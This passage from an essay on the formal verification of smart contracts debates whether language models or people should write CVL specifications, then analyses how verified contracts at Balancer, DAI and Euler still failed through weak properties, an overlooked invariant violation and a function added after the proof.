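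There is a need for model-written properties. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, observes that agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. Few contract developers can write CVL, and the principle that people should write properties doesn't protect a team that has none.

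The argument for human ownership of specifications starts from the fact that a prover can't supply them. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that formal verification moves the burden of precision from the code to the specification, which may be harder to write than the program if the application is messy. Programmers who write their own code work out what it should do as they write. When a model writes the code, that thinking is lost unless it happens elsewhere. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security.

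The two sides disagree less about AI Composer than the marketing suggests. Sagiv and Toman's *Harnessing LLMs to generate secure code* describes a process that produces a contract from a specification and ends with an audit of both. The phrase "trustworthy by default" leaves out that audit. The disagreement about AutoProver is more substantial, because a developer who can't write CVL may not be able to review it either.

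Google DeepMind's verification of parts of Signal, the protocol behind several messaging apps, shows a practical way to divide the work between people and models. According to a Punjabi-language article by ETV Bharat (2026), researchers drafted the specifications with the help of models, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote more than six million lines of Lean. The researchers also reintroduced two old bugs in a copy of the code, and the system proved that both versions were unsafe. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the work took four weeks and didn't cover the whole app. Most smart-contract teams can't afford that many experts, but they can reintroduce an old bug and check whether a rule fails.

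A person doesn't need to write every line of CVL. If a model proposes an invariant only to help prove another property, a mistake in it does little harm as long as the Prover must prove the invariant on the current code before any rule relies on it. There is no such check on the properties that state what customers are owed, or on assumptions that nobody proves. For the vault, a person could let a model write the ghost variable and its hooks, if somebody checks the assumptions in them, but should personally decide that a withdrawal reduces the balance, that customers can always get their money out, and what counts as a day.

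## Failures in contracts that had been formally verified

Specialists verified parts of Balancer, DAI and Euler, three large financial systems on Ethereum, and each later turned out to have a fault that no proof had ruled out. Thieves took more than $100 million from Balancer and about $197 million from Euler, while DAI's users lost nothing. All the faulty code dates from 2022 or earlier, before developers commonly used language models to write contracts, so these cases are evidence about human-written specifications for human-written code.

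### Balancer: a proof that ignored prices

Balancer runs pools in which users can swap one token for another. People who supply the tokens receive shares in the pool, called Balancer Pool Tokens or BPT. In 2022 Certora reviewed the Stable Pools of Balancer's second version. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), it proved two properties:

- The users' BPT balances never add up to more than the total supply of BPT.
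- Nobody can create new BPT without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error that neither property covers. When a user requests an exact amount of a token, the pool calculates the payment. It first multiplies the amount by a scaling factor, which puts different tokens on a common scale. The code rounded this result down, so the pool charged for slightly less than it sent.

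If the scaling factor is 1.05 and someone requests 19 of a token's smallest units, the correct scaled amount is 19.95, but the pool rounds this down to 19 and undercharges by roughly 5 per cent. On a request for millions of units, the error is still less than one unit, which is too small to notice. The developers knew about the rounding and wrote in a comment that they expected its impact to be minimal.

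In some pools, users can also swap BPT for the other tokens, and Balancer lets them owe the BPT until the end of the transaction. The attackers ran up a BPT debt to take out most of a pool's tokens, then made a long series of tiny swaps, more than 65 in one transaction according to Rekt's *Balancer*. Each swap took a little value out of the pool, and these small losses together lowered the price of BPT enough for the attackers to settle their debt for less than they had received.

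Both of Certora's properties can hold throughout such an attack. A swap between two ordinary tokens neither creates BPT nor changes anyone's BPT balance, so even a pool that gave its tokens away would satisfy them. As worded, the properties don't ensure that users' balances always reflect the assets in the pool, because the first compares BPT only with BPT and the second applies only when somebody creates more of it. Certora writes that they did ensure this, and Rekt's summary makes the proof sound even stronger, reporting that Certora had verified that the supply of BPT couldn't exceed the pool's assets.

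Certora concedes that its properties were too weak and names two that would have caught this kind of bug. One is that swapping a token for another and back never leaves the user with more than she started with. The other is that no operation lowers the value of a single BPT, which is the same property that the share vault with the rounding error needed.

Adding these properties in 2022 might not have been enough because, to make the proofs manageable, Certora had also abstracted away the functions that calculate prices. It now says that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. The faulty rounding was outside those functions, but it affected what a user paid only through them. If the abstraction lets them return any price, the round-trip property fails for a correct pool as well as for a faulty one. A more exact description of the price could work, but somebody would have to check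 that it matches the code, and Certora notes in its white paper that users sometimes skip this check.

Certora doesn't report running either of the new properties on the old code. For Balancer V3, it proved a round-trip rule, though on a simplified pool, and added tests where the real calculations were too complex for the Prover.

The fault was already in the code when Certora reviewed it. Rekt, citing the security company OpenZeppelin, reports that the change that made the attack possible was introduced in July 2021 and by September 2021 had reached the type of pool that the attackers robbed. The security company Trail of Bits had flagged similar rounding in another type of pool that year, but couldn't determine whether it was exploitable.

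Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million across nine blockchains, while Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, put it at more than $120 million. Rekt reports an estimate of about $128 million and counts $38.4 million as recovered or frozen.

### DAI: an equation that everyone believed

DAI is a digital currency whose price is meant to stay at one US dollar. Users create it by borrowing against collateral. For each type of collateral $i$, the main contract stores the debt in units, $A_i$, and a rate $r_i$ that grows as interest accumulates, so that the debt in DAI is $A_i \cdot r_i$. Let $D$ be all the DAI in existence and $v$ the debt that has no collateral behind it. The "Fundamental Equation of DAI" is then

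$$D = v + \sum_i A_i \cdot r_i$$

The developers had relied on this equation since 2018, and some thought it could be proved mathematically. Engineers had already verified the system with another tool, the K Framework, but those proofs covered individual functions. *Formally Verifying a Real World Smart Contract* (Mota, Yang and Teixeira, 2023) adds that proofs made with KLab, a tool based on K, used a hand-made version of the contracts that simplified much of the real system.

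Barry and Kirstein, in *When Invariants Aren't*, describe what happened when engineers from MakerDAO, the organisation behind DAI, and Certora wrote the equation as a CVL invariant. The Prover found a violation in `init`, the function that sets up a new type of collateral. Simplified, it looks like this:

```solidity
function init(bytes32 kind) external auth {
    require(rate[kind] == 0);
    rate[kind] = 1;
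}
```

The `require` is there to stop anyone from setting up the same type twice, and it treats a rate of zero as proof that the type is new. But another function, `fold`, which updates the rate, can set it back to zero after people have borrowed. With one type of collateral and no unbacked debt, the violation goes like this:

| Step | $A$ | $r$ | $D$ | $A \cdot r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| users have borrowed 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
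| `fold` lowers the rate to zero | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `init` runs a second time | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

`fold` preserves the equation because it adjusts $D$ along with the rate. `init` does what its code suggests, so a property such as "if the rate is zero, `init` sets it to one and changes nothing else" always holds. Even a complete set of such properties for each function would not have revealed the problem, because the earlier specification lacked a statement about the contract as a whole.

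The counterexample could easily have passed for a false alarm. It started from a type of collateral that had debt but a rate of zero, which looks impossible, and the Prover does sometimes start from impossible states. An author in a hurry might have excluded the state, writing `units` for $A$:

```
preserved init(bytes32 kind) { require units(kind) == 0; }
```

Adding an assumption would have removed the violation, and a vacuity check would have found nothing wrong, since `init` still completes for a type that really is new. The engineers instead asked whether the contract could reach the state that produced the violation, and they were able to answer because they knew how `fold` worked.

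No money was at risk, because only the system's governance and the contracts it trusts can call the two functions. Governance could already do worse damage in other ways, and a delay on its actions gives users time to leave. Barry and Kirstein also point out that a pass would not have proved the whole equation. That would also have required showing that the contract's running totals, such as $D$, equal the sums they represent.

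### Euler: a function added after the proof

Euler is a lending system in which users' collateral must cover their debts. DeFiSafety (2023), a site that reviews such systems, dates Certora's formal verification of Euler to 31 October 2021, about six weeks before Euler launched. It reports that Certora found nine issues, three with high severity, but doesn't list the properties that Certora proved.

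The function that the attacker used in March 2023 wasn't in Euler's contracts at launch. According to Euler Finance's *War & Peace*, a researcher reported a smaller bug after the launch that could let someone steal the first deposit in a new market. The developers' repair, in place by July 2022, included a new function called `donateToReserves`. They could add it because Euler's main contract passed calls to modules that an administrator could replace. An auditor reviewed the repair before it went live, and Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that this auditor, Sherlock, later took responsibility for missing the flaw in the new function.

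`donateToReserves` lets users give some of their collateral to the system's reserves. Like the vault in the earlier examples, the contract was missing a single line, in this case a check that the remaining collateral still covers the user's debts. Stephens, who runs the security company Veridise, notes that Euler's other functions for moving funds, such as `withdraw` and `transfer`, all end with that check.

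Giving away collateral sounds like a poor way to steal money. It worked because Euler sold the collateral of users who couldn't cover their debts at a discount of up to 20 per cent. Here is a version with small numbers:

1. The attacker builds up collateral of 100 and a debt of 95, so his own stake is 5.
2. He donates 20, which leaves collateral of 80 against the same debt of 95.
3. His second account buys the 80 for 64, at the full discount. The payment reduces the debt to 31, which he never repays.

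The second account gains 16, so the attacker is 11 ahead after subtracting the original stake of 5. Euler's reserves have gained 20, but 31 of debt will never be repaid, so the system has lost the same 11. The real attacker took about $197 million and eventually returned assets that were by then worth about $240 million because the price of ether had risen.

A CVL rule against this attack can be short. Suppose `covered(user)` is true when a user's collateral covers her debts:

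```
rule debtsStayCovered(address user, method f) {
    env e;
    calldataarg args;
    require covered(user);
    f(e, args);
    assert covered(user);
}
```

The variable `f` stands for every function in the contract that the Prover receives. If Certora had proved this rule in October 2021, the result would have been correct but would not have covered `donateToReserves`, which was written the following year. If someone had run the same rule on the repaired code in July 2022, `f` would have included that function, and the donation in the example would have been a counterexample. Certora advertises this reuse of rules in the white paper with the slogan "Specify Once, Verify Often". Euler Finance mentions the audit of the repair but no new run of the Prover.

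Euler's formal verification applied to older code, so its loss is not evidence that a proof was wrong or a property weak. The system was still listed as formally verified, and readers had no easy way to know which code the label covered.

Euler later rebuilt its system, and Certora proved a property that Euler Finance calls the "Holy Grail" of the new version's verification. Euler says that "a user's health should not change unless their balances or the prices" of their assets do. Taken literally, this description would permit the 2023 attack, because the donation changed the attacker's balance. The rule that Certora proved may well be stricter, but a customer who reads only the description can't tell whether the proof excludes that attack.

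### What two thefts and a near miss can establish

Balancer's specification was weak and Euler's proof was out of date, so a vacuity check would not have prevented either theft. The accounts do not attribute either theft to a wrong verdict from a prover. The one instance of vacuity they describe was harmless. The DAI contract's fallback function, which runs when a call matches no other function, always reverts, so the engineers left it out of the invariant to avoid a sanity warning.

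This is weak evidence that vacuous properties rarely cause losses. The accounts describe properties in ordinary language, which doesn't show whether a rule was vacuous. An investigator would have to rerun the CVL to find out. Some teams will also have caught vacuous rules with sanity checks before they published anything, and mistakes corrected in time don't lead to post-mortems.

These cases also cannot show how often verified contracts fail. Certora reported in its 2022 white paper that it had analyzed hundreds of contracts, but dividing the number of known thefts by that figure would not give a failure rate. Some of those contracts may have undiscovered faults or faults not worth exploiting, and a contract with two verified properties counts the same as one with fifty. Large thefts also attract investigators, whereas a violated equation that loses nobody any money becomes public only if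 whoever finds it writes about it.

Certora wrote the account of its own work on Balancer and co-wrote the one about DAI. It has a commercial interest in both accounts, although admitting that its properties were too weak works against that interest. Its claim that two further properties would have caught the Balancer bug is plausible, but Certora chose them after it knew how the attack worked. A fairer test would be to give the 2022 code to engineers who have never heard of the attack and count how many write either property.
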